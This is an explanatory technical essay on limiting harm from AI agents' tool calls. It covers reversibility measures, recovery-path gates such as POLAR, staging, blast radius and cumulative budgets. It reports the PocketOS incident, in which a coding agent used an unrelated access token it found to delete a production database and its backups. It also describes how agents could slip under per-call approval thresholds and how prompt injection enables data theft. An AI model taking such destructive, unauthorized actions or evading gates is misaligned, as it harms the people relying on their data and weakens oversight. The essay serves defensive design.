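Recovery is also an action with side effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes how an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint can repeat its work with slightly different requests. Outside systems treat these requests as new, so a payment may go out twice. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey include any way to roll back. A gate that checks an agent's deletions but allows every undo would not have prevented the loss of the colleague's paragraph.

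### Reachability on the same cases

Relative reachability and attainable utility take the state into account, so they should do better than labels here, and with backups they do. As in the folder example, a deletion scores zero or close to it if the state includes a permanent backup. Inaction rollouts can also handle a backup that expires, because they compare a future in which the file is gone for good with one in which it still exists.

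Recovery is a harder test when someone else has edited the file after the agent. Suppose a file has two paragraphs, A and B. The agent changes A to A′, and a colleague then changes B to B′. A permanent snapshot holds the original file. The agent can write any version of either paragraph except B′, which it can't recreate once no copy is left. The table lists each attempt at recovery as a new action and gives its undiscounted unreachability, which is 0 if the baseline can still be reached and 1 if it can't.

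| Recovery | File afterward | Baseline: starting state (A, B) | Baseline: inaction (A, B′) | Baseline: stepwise inaction (A′, B′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | A, B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-way merge | A, B′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the file alone | A′, B′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the baseline is the starting state, destroying the colleague's work carries no penalty. Discounting makes this worse, because only the destructive recovery then has a penalty of 0. The other two get a small penalty because the agent would need another step to return to the original file. The same fault led Krakovna and colleagues' agents to take the sushi off the belt.

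The inaction baseline gives the right answer for the file, and it resembles a careful definition of undo. In *Baseline* (2025), a design for keeping versions of data, undoing a past operation should produce what "would have happened" if that operation had been skipped and all the later ones had still run.

The two ideas differ when later work depends on the agent's action. In the database experiment, someone added a row to a table that the agent had created. Without the agent's action, neither the table nor the row would exist, so dropping both matches the inaction baseline exactly and scores 0. The stepwise baseline avoids this error by comparing dropping the table with leaving it alone at that moment, when the row exists, and gives a score of 1.

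So only the stepwise baseline detects both losses. But as with the open door, it gives the agent no reason to clean up, because leaving the mistake in the file and removing it both score 0. An easy precaution with any of the baselines is for the agent to save the current file before restoring the old one, so that B′ survives and the restoration is itself reversible.

Compensation causes a different problem. Suppose the state includes whether SQLite's internal table exists, and the agent can't remove that table. The agent then can't return to the original state, so unreachability is 1, the same as for deleting the only copy of a customer's record. Relative reachability also gives both changes the same score, 0.5, as it did for the payroll ledger and the vacation photo.

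Attainable utility does better if the designer chooses suitable goals. If there is one goal per customer record, the leftover table affects no goals and the lost record affects one. A refund would largely cancel a mistaken charge's effect on a goal that depends on the customer's balance. To choose these goals, the designer must decide which differences are acceptable, as R2 also requires.

These scores depend on which facts the state includes. Waghmare and Sufi's description of a Git repository included the merge markers but left out the reflog, Git's record of where a branch has pointed. The failed undo was detected only because the description included the markers, and adding the reflog would have made even the ordinary undo fail. Sah and colleagues likewise ignore file timestamps when they check whether an agent has recovered a state.

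Both measures depend only on what the agent itself can do, so an agent that locks itself out of a folder gets the same unreachability score as one that destroys the folder. The five classes separate these cases as R3 and R4. A reachability measure could also separate them if a gate calculated it twice, once for the agent alone and once for the agent with an administrator's help.

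## Requiring a recovery path before acting

When the agent proposes a call, a gate can check the state, the actor and the moment, none of which a label fixed in advance can reflect. For a deletion, the gate looks for the specific steps that would undo it now, rather than looking up whether "delete" is reversible. If it finds none, it blocks the call or asks a person.

### Reverse plans, sagas and resets

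Classical planning describes a state as the set of facts that are true in it. An action can run only if its preconditions hold, and it adds some facts and removes others. In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) define an action as reversible over a chosen set of states if one fixed sequence of further actions, called a reverse plan, always leads back to the state in which the action ran.

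In the folder example, the reverse plan for deleting a file is to restore it, which requires a snapshot. Deletion is therefore reversible only in states where a snapshot exists. A gate only has to check the current state, but finding a reverse plan can still be slow. Deciding whether a reasonably short plan works for all states is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, wanted to stop long database transactions from delaying shorter ones. They split a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, called a saga, and let other work run in between. If a step fails, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already completed. For example, a travel site that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't find a rental car would cancel both bookings. In Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a workflow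 records how to undo each step as it goes, and the undo steps don't have to run in exact reverse order.

A compensation can fail too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes compensation as a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies. Restate, which makes software for running such workflows, tells developers to make compensations safe to repeat, since a retried refund might otherwise pay the customer twice. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which applies sagas to AI agents, points out that an agent told only to recover has to infer the data it needs from the conversation and the tool descriptions.

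In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn a second policy whose only purpose is to return to the starting state. Estimating how well that policy would do from a given state gives a graded measure of reversibility, which the agent can use to avoid states it probably couldn't return from. However, the agent has to practice returning, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a production database.

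### How POLAR checks a call

A saga runs its compensations after something has gone wrong. POLAR, the gate built by Kang and colleagues, requires a way back before the agent acts. It relies on a hand-written ontology, a structured description of what can undo what, which uses five relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes the change | w |
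| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own change while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool undoes the change except for a named loss, such as a fee | w × (1 − loss weight) |
| Consumption | The call uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use certificate | 0 |
| External side effect | The call reaches outside the system, for example by email | 0 |

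Here w, a number up to 1, is the ontology writer's confidence in the entry. The loss weight measures how serious the named loss is.

Before each call that would change something, POLAR rebuilds its description of the current state from actual records, not from the agent's own account of what it did. The reverse search then goes through the proposed calls from last to first, looks up what could undo each one, and assembles the results into candidate recovery paths. A path's score is that of its weakest step:

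- score(path) = the minimum of the scores of its steps

If at least one path scores 0.80 or more, the gate allows the call. Otherwise, it blocks the call and reports the step that caused the problem. None of this needs a language model. A model can draft ontology entries for a new tool, but the search ignores them until a person approves them.

POLAR doesn't simulate the state after the call or test the recovery, so a recovery path is only a hypothesis about what would work. If the writer of a tool's entry forgets to record that the tool also sends an email, the gate can approve the call based on an entry that covers only the database.

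### One airline booking

Suppose a customer wants a $400 flight and the agent proposes to book it (all numbers here are invented). The search finds that canceling compensates for booking, with a cancellation fee as the loss. If w is 0.95 and the fee's loss weight is 0.10, the path scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the booking goes ahead. With a loss weight of 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and the gate would block the booking. The cutoff is a loss weight of about 0.16. If the sequence also included emailing the customer a certificate, the email would be the weakest step, with a score of 0, so the whole path would score 0.

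The writer sets the loss weight in advance for a class of loss, not for each booking. A weight of 0.10 suits a $40 fee on a $400 ticket. On a $60 ticket, the same fee is two-thirds of the price, but the score is still 0.855 unless the writer has created a separate class for cheap tickets. The score therefore still depends on a coarse category, in this case one for the cost of recovery.

The scores are also less finely graded than the formula suggests. In 979 recovery paths that POLAR accepted, Kang and colleagues found only four values: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. Because the minimum does not depend on the number of steps, a path with ten cancellation fees scores the same as a path with one.

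The gate can also block the recovery step. Canceling a reservation was among the airline actions that POLAR blocked most often, because rebooking creates a new reservation and the search found no acceptable way to undo the cancellation. An agent could therefore be allowed to book because it can cancel, and then be blocked from canceling. A working system would need an exception for recovery steps, narrow enough that an agent couldn't use it for ordinary cancellations.

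### Results in simulated customer service

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on tau-squared-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They used six models and three domains (airline, retail and telecom), with 150 runs for each combination, both with and without the gate. The table shows how the gate changed the average task reward, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | Airline reward without a gate | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
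|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

The average reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. These averages leave out runs that ended in an error, which made up more than half of the runs for some combinations. When Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs that finished both with and without the gate, the four airline gains ranged from 0.067 to 0.137, and the smallest, for Gemini, was not clearly different from zero.

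It is doubtful that even these gains came from the search for recovery paths. In separate tests with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version refused almost every change, yet it raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent probably makes many wrong changes, and refusing nearly every change keeps most of the wrong ones out of the database.

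Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. Suppose the agent is about to refund the wrong customer. The task fails whether the refund goes through or the gate stops it and the agent gives up, so the reward is 0 in both cases, even though the gate prevented a loss. If the gate instead refuses a return that the customer asked for, the reward falls from 1 to 0 and the refusal prevents no harm. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges in retail because the ontology lists them as external side effects. Nobody labeled its 1,745 refusals as justified or not, so its false positive and false negative rates are unknown.

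### Saving the earlier state first

When the search finds no way back, the system can sometimes create one by saving what the call is about to change. Waghmare and Sufi treat this prior-state capture as a contract with several terms:

- **Scope:** The deployment declares which state it will save and how to restore it.
- **Confirmation:** The copy must exist before the call runs.
- **Retention:** The declaration says how long the copy will last.
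- **Record:** The log entry for the call points to the copy.

If the capture fails, the call returns to the class it would have had without one. In tests with four files, making the capture unavailable returned the edit to the irreversible class, and the gate withheld it every time. A saved copy covers only what it contains, so a copy of a private file doesn't make it safe to change other files, make a payment, or trigger an automated process that reads the file.

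The contract depends on the system that carries it out. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier checks that someone has declared and confirmed a capture, but doesn't make the copy or test it. The small open-source tool doover analyzes each shell command, copies the affected files if the command looks destructive, and then lets it run. It treats any command it can't fully interpret as potentially destructive. This is a good use for a coarse category, because a false positive uses some disk space instead of causing another prompt.

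Capture may not reduce the number of prompts by much, though. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their gate would have requested approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have done so 1,904 times, and simulated captures removed one of those requests. The captures removed another 14 from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions. Only 15 calls across all the runs were eligible for capture, all of them additions to files. The runs came from benchmarks about banking, travel, customer service and office work, so a coding agent, which edits files often, would presumably benefit more.

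### Changing the action instead of classifying it

A developer can also change what a call does, so that the dangerous version no longer happens immediately. With **staging**, the system holds a change in a separate place until someone commits it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a filesystem called YoloFS that does this for everything an agent writes or deletes. They first studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome of recovery was known, 40% of the cases involved permanent loss, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. (People are probably more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute.)

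YoloFS shows the agent what each command changed and lets it go back to an earlier staged state. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they were staged, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but with it they needed less input from the user. The user still has to review the changes at the end, and one long review might get as little attention as many short prompts.

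Staging also works outside the filesystem. Another small open-source project, walkback, holds an agent's email as a draft, so it can be canceled before it is sent. Some booking services let a customer reserve first and confirm later, and usually drop the reservation if no confirmation arrives. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) and *Cordon* (2026) apply staging to whole tasks, with a check before the effects become final. But an agent that needs a reply to its email can't make progress while the email is a draft.

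**Soft deletion** hides an item and permanently removes it only later, so the deletion can be undone in the meantime. S3's delete markers and a computer's trash folder work this way. Soft deletion is the wrong choice when a customer asks a company to erase an account, because the data should then be impossible to restore.

A **dry run** reports what a command would do without doing it. For "delete everything older than January", it lists the matching files, so the gate can count them before any are deleted. The list may be out of date by the time the real command runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds a data snapshot validated and ready for promotion. Before the agent acts, the snapshot's version number changes, either because of a harmless audit update or because the snapshot has failed validation. A gate that compares version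 numbers would stop the agent in both cases, while one that rechecks whether the snapshot is eligible would stop it only in the second.

### The argument for changing the tools

*Revisable by Design* gives a theoretical reason to change the tools. It considers users who change their minds while an agent is working, and sorts actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. In this paper, "idempotent" means that the action changes nothing, whereas the Model Context Protocol also uses the word for a deletion that is safe to repeat. The table compares the four classes with POLAR's relations and Waghmare and Sufi's classes.

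| Action | POLAR | *Revisable by Design* | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | No entry needed | Idempotent | R0 |
| Make a change that has an exact undo | Inverse or bounded | Reversible | R1 |
| Make a booking that has a cancellation fee | Compensation | Compensable | R2 |
| Remove access that only an administrator can restore | No separate class | No separate class | R3 |
| Delete the only copy of some data | Consumption | Irreversible | R4 |
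| Send an email | External side effect | Compensable | R4 |

The schemes disagree about email because they have different purposes. If a user emails invitations to an indoor dinner and then decides to hold a barbecue instead, a second email corrects the first well enough, but it can't take back a confidential attachment.

The main theoretical result follows almost directly from the definitions. Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, any fix has a cost, and if the action was irreversible, no fix can fully satisfy the user. Better planning at that point doesn't help, but it does help to give the tools cancellation functions, make their actions reversible by default, or move the irreversible steps to the end of the task.

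*Revisable by Design* also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. It claims that a lower ratio means more actions with unavoidable costs. But the ratio counts tools rather than calls, so an agent with nine reversible tools and one that sends irreversible payments has a ratio of 0.9 whether it makes no payments or fifty.

In the experiments, each user changed the request just after the agent had done something that conflicted with the new version. One method kept all the work before the first conflict and undid the rest. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded an average of 0.78 steps per run. Undoing everything and starting over scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41 steps. A language model graded the results. The tools were simulated, so every compensation was available and none depended on another company's refund policy.

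### Where recovery paths run out

Disclosure can't be reversed. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a program containing a malicious component. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the component reads the user's private login key and changes the settings of the command shell. Staging would hold back the change to the settings, but it can't undo the reading of the key, so YoloFS also has to control which files a command may read. Replacing a stolen key limits further misuse but doesn't recover anything the thief has already copied.

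Recovery paths can also expire, as when a free cancellation period ends or a saved copy is deleted. A retention period helps only if it lasts longer than it takes someone to notice the mistake. Where Zhong and colleagues' reports show whether and when users discovered the harm, 10% discovered it only later and 8% never did. Even a prompt and complete restoration may come too late to prevent harm. A gate that required a recovery path would still allow the eighth harmful call among the 1,000 deletes, because that file had a snapshot.

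When an action involves an outside system, it's harder for an agent to know what needs undoing. An error message from a payment service doesn't prove that the payment failed, since the connection may have broken after the money moved. An agent that guesses wrong could refund a payment that never happened. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents with limited permissions, records evidence for settling such cases but doesn't compensate automatically. It treats each compensation, such as a refund, as a new action that needs its own authorization.

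Other people's reactions are the hardest to reverse, because those people have made their own decisions. A customer who receives a mistaken cancellation notice may book with a competitor before the correction arrives. Other agents may also have used the result in their own work, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may then require coordination with the others. Its design sorts actions in advance into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. It therefore still relies on a category when no recovery path exists.

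## Scale: how much one action affects

A recovery path shows whether someone can undo an action, but not how much they would have to undo. *The Write Side of the Agent*, a tianpan.co blog post for engineers, contrasts updating one user's preferences with sending a notification to fifty thousand users, and argues that the two need different levels of approval even if someone could technically reverse both. According to Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, the company's reviewers ask what actions an agent can take, including whether it can write, and ask separately about its blast radius.

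### Number, value and reach

A label hides how many objects a call touches, how much each one matters, and how far the effects spread beyond the object that the call names. The number can depend on a single missing argument:

- `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE id = 7823;`
- `DELETE FROM bookings;`

Commands in the category "delete" can remove very different amounts of data. If each booking has its own ID, a delete command that filters by ID removes at most one booking, but the same command without the filter removes all of them. Wildcards cause the same problem in a command shell. `rm *.tmp` removes the temporary files in a folder, but `rm * .tmp`, with a stray space, removes nearly every file there.

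A gate can detect a missing filter from the query text, but it needs a dry run to count the rows that match a filter such as `WHERE status = 'old'`.

The number of records an action affects doesn't measure their value. Ten thousand expired login sessions matter less than one payroll ledger, but the database doesn't show this unless someone has recorded it, for example by marking certain tables as critical.

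Counting also misses effects on linked items. A database designer can link two tables so that deleting a customer also deletes the customer's orders. The gate would then count one matching row, even if the deletion also removed a thousand orders. Files can have similar links. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports a case involving junctions, which are entries that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the computer.

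A gate can estimate reach if it has a map of what depends on what. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that proposes repairs for failing online services and calculates a blast radius for each one:

- B(a) = the sum, over all services s within d connections of the target, of w(s) × p(s | a)

Here w(s) is the traffic that service s receives, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that action a will degrade it. Suppose an agent wants to restart a login service that has a weight of 0.6 and a 90% chance of being degraded. A checkout service that depends on it has a weight of 0.3 and a 50% chance. The blast radius is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.69. Restarting an isolated reporting service with a weight of 0.05 and the same 90% chance scores 0.045, even though both actions belong to the category "restart".

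GuardedAct then turns the score back into a label of low, medium or high, using cutoffs taken from 50 past incidents. The label reflects the state of the system, but a score just above the upper cutoff and one ten times as large are both labeled "high". Traffic is also a poor measure of a service's value. A payroll service may get hardly any requests until payday.

### The nine-second deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, later gave the account of Railway, which hosted the database. Both companies had reputations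 to protect, but their accounts agree on the call that deleted the database.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file, where Crane's company had stored it for managing web domains. The agent then sent Railway's API a single request containing the operation volumeDelete and the volume's ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

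Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it answered that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own earlier behavior is weak evidence, but this one fits the task the agent was doing.

The call deleted only one volume, but that volume was enormously valuable to PocketOS, and the call also deleted its backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself, and that the most recent copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

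The data survived, however, because Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. By then, the data had been missing for more than 30 hours. The deletion was reversible, but only Railway could reverse it, which made recovery hard for PocketOS.

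The same deletion would have been easy to undo if made in Railway's dashboard, which waited 48 hours before removing a volume, but the API removed it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. In a reply on its forum, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway said it was also separating backups from volumes.

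Those changes protect volumes, but an agent or a person can destroy the same data from inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer described running a command that deletes a section of a database and everything that depends on it. The customer asked for the same kind of rescue PocketOS had received. A reply called these "two very different scenarios" because Railway keeps a snapshot in case someone deletes a volume, which is part of Railway's own infrastructure.

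### Which checks would have caught it

The Model Context Protocol's hints would not have helped, because the agent used the command shell, whose label has to cover every possible command, instead of a labeled tool for deleting volumes. The web request's method wouldn't have helped either, because it was POST, which APIs of this type commonly use for both reading and writing. A list of dangerous commands such as `rm` would also have missed the call. Even the written rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive *Git* commands, so it didn't literally cover a request to Railway.

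Some coarse checks would have stopped the call, such as asking about every shell command, blocking network connections by default as Codex's sandbox can, or searching the text for "delete". But each would have treated the deletion of an empty test volume the same way. The approval prompt would also have shown a volume ID, a string of letters and digits that doesn't reveal whether the volume belongs to production. A user who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved the call.

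Requiring a recovery path might also have failed. A gate that checked only whether the volume had a backup would have allowed the call, which deleted the backup along with the volume. The gate also has to confirm that the call cannot affect the backup.

The most useful fact was which environment and service depended on the volume, and Crane suggests that Railway should have displayed this in a warning before the deletion. Looking it up would have distinguished the production database from a test volume, which no label based on the call could do.

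If the token had worked only in staging, the call would have failed whatever the agent believed. Crane says that Railway's customers couldn't limit a token to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab says that they could limit one to a single project or environment, but concedes that this option wasn't obvious when creating a token.

### Risk scores for a million tool calls

The 0.8% figure for irreversible calls in Anthropic's February 2026 study counts every call equally. If the PocketOS deletion had been in the sample and Claude had judged it irreversible, it would have added one to the total, just as an email to a single customer would.

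Claude also scored the risk of each call in the study from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each cluster. The middle column below shows how a gate that separates reads from writes would probably classify some of these clusters.

| What the agents did | Likely category | Average risk |
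|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and displayed patients' medical records | Read | 4.4 |
| Deployed fixes to live web applications | Write | 3.6 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | Write | 2.2 |
| Sent meeting reminders | Write | 1.7 |

A gate that allowed reads but required confirmation for writes would stop the meeting reminders and allow retrieval of the medical records. Retrieving a record doesn't change the database, but it can disclose private information.

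We can't conclude much more than this from the scores. Claude had no fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic treats the scores as comparative, not absolute, so a score of 4.4 doesn't mean twice the risk of 2.2. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and if Claude took some of them for simulations, that may have lowered their average score. Many of the riskiest clusters were probably security tests.

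The averages also hide scale. A $5 trade and a $5 million trade would go into the same cluster. Claude could see the conversation that led to a call, but Anthropic couldn't link separate requests into whole sessions, so an agent retrieving one patient's record would look much like one working through an entire hospital's records.

### One file, ten files and a hundred

Researchers designed impact measures to distinguish such cases, and the folder example shows how well they do. The scores below are for a folder of 100 files with no snapshot. The attainable utility score uses one auxiliary reward per file.

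| Measure | 1 file deleted | 10 deleted | 100 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.999 | More than 0.999 |
| Attainable utility | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.99 |

Unreachability is no better than the label here. Relative reachability ranks the three deletions correctly, but its scores for ten and a hundred files differ by less than 0.001, so a gate that had to estimate those scores could easily get the order wrong. Only attainable utility separates the scores enough to set one threshold between one file and ten, and another between ten and a hundred.

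Even this depends on what counts as one object. Suppose PocketOS had 100 volumes and the designer gave each one an auxiliary reward. Deleting the production volume would score 0.0099, the same as deleting an empty one. If the designer instead gave one reward to each reservation in the database, the same deletion would score close to 1.

### Many small actions

A threshold on each call also fails if the agent divides its work into small enough pieces. Suppose a gate requires human approval for any call that deletes more than 50 records. An agent that deletes 49 at a time can remove 4,900 records in 100 calls without needing approval. The agent may not be trying to evade the gate, since many programs process records in batches.

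A cumulative budget limits the total instead. If cₜ is the cost of call t, the gate allows the call only if:

- c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ ≤ B

With a budget B of 200 records per day, the agent's first four calls delete 196 records, and the gate stops the fifth. However the agent divides its work, it can't delete more than 200 records in a day without approval. A legitimate cleanup of 4,900 expired records would also stop at the fifth call, but the user could approve the rest at once instead of answering a prompt for every batch.

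*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends budget caps as the outermost of several nested limits, with rate limits just inside them. A rate limit alone is much weaker, because an agent held to ten records per minute can still delete 14,400 in a day, though someone has more time to notice. Neither limit would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the gate had counted the volume as one object.

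A budget for reads should count distinct records, since reading the same one twice reveals little new. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that lists a database's contents through many small queries, each of them permitted. The proposed system tracks which tables, files and accounts the agent has accessed, and looks for trends such as a rising rate of sensitive reads.

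Adding up risk levels would not catch that agent. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* compares ways of completing a task by assigning a penalty of 0 to each low-risk tool, 1 to each medium-risk tool and 4 to each high-risk tool. Ten thousand calls to a low-risk tool would still add up to 0. The paper acknowledges that its levels miss dangers that arise from a sequence of calls.

Other systems accumulate suspicion instead of damage. *DreamGuard* (2026) can hold an action that would pass by itself if enough risk has built up over earlier steps. *FinHarness* (2026), a guardrail for financial agents, scores users' requests partly by the amount of money involved and keeps a running score for the session that fades over time. Fading makes sense for suspicion, because an odd request matters less after a long stretch of normal ones, but less sense for damage, because files deleted earlier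 are still missing. If a score loses a fifth of its value at each step and each call adds 0.1, it never rises above 0.5, no matter how many files the agent deletes.

The choice of baseline leads to the same problem. The stepwise baseline includes all earlier losses, so a gate that uses it measures only new ones. An inaction baseline that restarts each morning works more like a budget. With this baseline, an agent that has deleted ten of 100 files one by one scores about 0.1 on attainable utility, almost the same as if it had deleted them together. Unlike a simple running total, this score falls when the agent restores a file.

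A budget for one session can't limit an agent that starts a new session or passes work to other agents. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for supervising groups of agents, describes one agent reading from a sensitive source and a later one writing related data into a different application. Armstrong and Levinstein had the same worry about many low-impact AIs. An organization can instead set one budget for the whole database, so that every agent's deletions count toward the same limit. But a routine cleanup by one agent may use up the allowance that another needs for an urgent repair.

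## Consequences that come later or through other actions

A budget limits the damage an agent has already done, but some calls do no damage when they run. A delayed effect happens some time after the call, with no further action by the agent. A trigger causes other software or a person to do something harmful. In a combination, several calls that would each be harmless alone cause harm together.

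### A storage rule, a settings file and a status update

Amazon's S3 storage service lets customers add rules that delete objects at a certain age. A sample rule in AWS's *Examples of S3 Lifecycle configurations* deletes files in a tax folder ten years after their creation. Suppose an agent adds a rule with a 30-day limit to cut storage costs. The storage holds 1,000 files, 900 of them older than that, and versioning is off. The call itself only adds a setting, so a developer could honestly label it a non-destructive write. But according to AWS's *Managing the lifecycle of objects*, a new rule also applies to existing objects, so S3 will queue the 900 files for removal. AWS runs these rules once a day, so all 900 files may be gone within a day unless someone removes the rule before the next run.

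Other delayed effects appear only when someone needs what the agent changed. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cleans up log files, which nobody misses until an audit. In another example, an agent changes a computer's main version of the Python programming language to get one project running. The project works, but other services that depend on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the whole system.

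As an example of a trigger, suppose a company's software redeploys its website whenever a certain settings file changes. An agent tidying the file lowers the maximum number of database connections from 200 to 20. The edit changes one line, which could be restored from a saved copy in a second. But it also starts a deployment, the live site runs out of connections, and for ten minutes customers can't pay. Restoring the file starts a second deployment, which repairs the site but doesn't recover the lost sales. The same edit to a file that no program watches would be harmless. A person can also react to a change, as when an agent marks an invoice "approved" and a clerk pays it.

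*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system for enforcing security rules on agents' tools and includes a case study of two tools used together. One reads database records, and the other updates projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The system rejects any tool that both reads sensitive data and communicates with the outside, but it allows these two because neither does both. If a user then asks for a progress report on a customer's complaint, the agent could read the customer's record and post an update containing the customer's phone number where outsiders can see it. *OpenAgentFlow* calls such cases "session-level action risks" and notes that they can occur even when no agent involved is malicious.

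A gate would need different information in each case. A lookup could show how many files are over 30 days old. To judge the edited settings file, the gate would need a list of the programs that watch it, and often nobody has written one. To judge the combination, it would need the history of the session, which it can record itself.

### Reading changes what an agent can reveal

Reading a customer's record doesn't change it, but any later call that sends something out could include what the agent learned from it. For example, if the agent reads the record and then posts an update, the update could reveal information from the record. If the agent posts the update first, it can't, even though the session contains the same two calls with the same two labels.

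Relative reachability can distinguish reading a confidential record from leaking it if the state includes what outsiders know. With one record and one outsider, there are two possible states, because the outsider either knows the contents or doesn't. If the outsider doesn't know them yet, both states are reachable until the agent sends the record. Sending it scores 1/2 because nobody can make the outsider forget, which leaves only one state reachable. Reading it scores 0, since the agent can still keep the secret. Sending it to someone who already knows the contents also scores 0.

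This puts the penalty on the right call, but the gate needs information about what the message contains and what the recipient already knows, and neither is usually in a database.

### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

An agent can disclose private data by accident if it has the data and a way to send it. For an outsider to steal the data through the agent, the outsider must also be able to influence what the agent does. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, a blog post by a software developer, lists three conditions that together make such theft possible:

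- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate with the outside.

An attacker can steal data through an agent because language models follow instructions in the content they read and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. The theft requires that the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and can send data outside.

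Most tools meet only some of the conditions. The table gives typical cases.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the user's email | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look up customer records | Yes | No | No |
| Read web pages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send email | No | No | Yes |

Reading web pages counts as outside communication because requesting a page also sends information to the site. None of the four tools meets all three conditions alone, but an agent that can search email and read web pages does. An agent that can only look up customer records and send email doesn't meet all three, although it could still disclose a record by accident.

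The Model Context Protocol project drew the same conclusion in March 2026. It wrote that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server", because users routinely combine tools from several servers. Whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what other tools the agent has. The openWorldHint could help a client notice that a session mixes private sources with outside contact, but none of the four hints records whether a tool reads private data.

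Willison recommends removing one of the three conditions instead of trying to detect attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 92%. Outside communication is usually the easiest condition to remove. In June 2026, Willison welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which uses fixed rules to limit outgoing network requests. The mode disables some features, and planted instructions can still distort the agent's answers.

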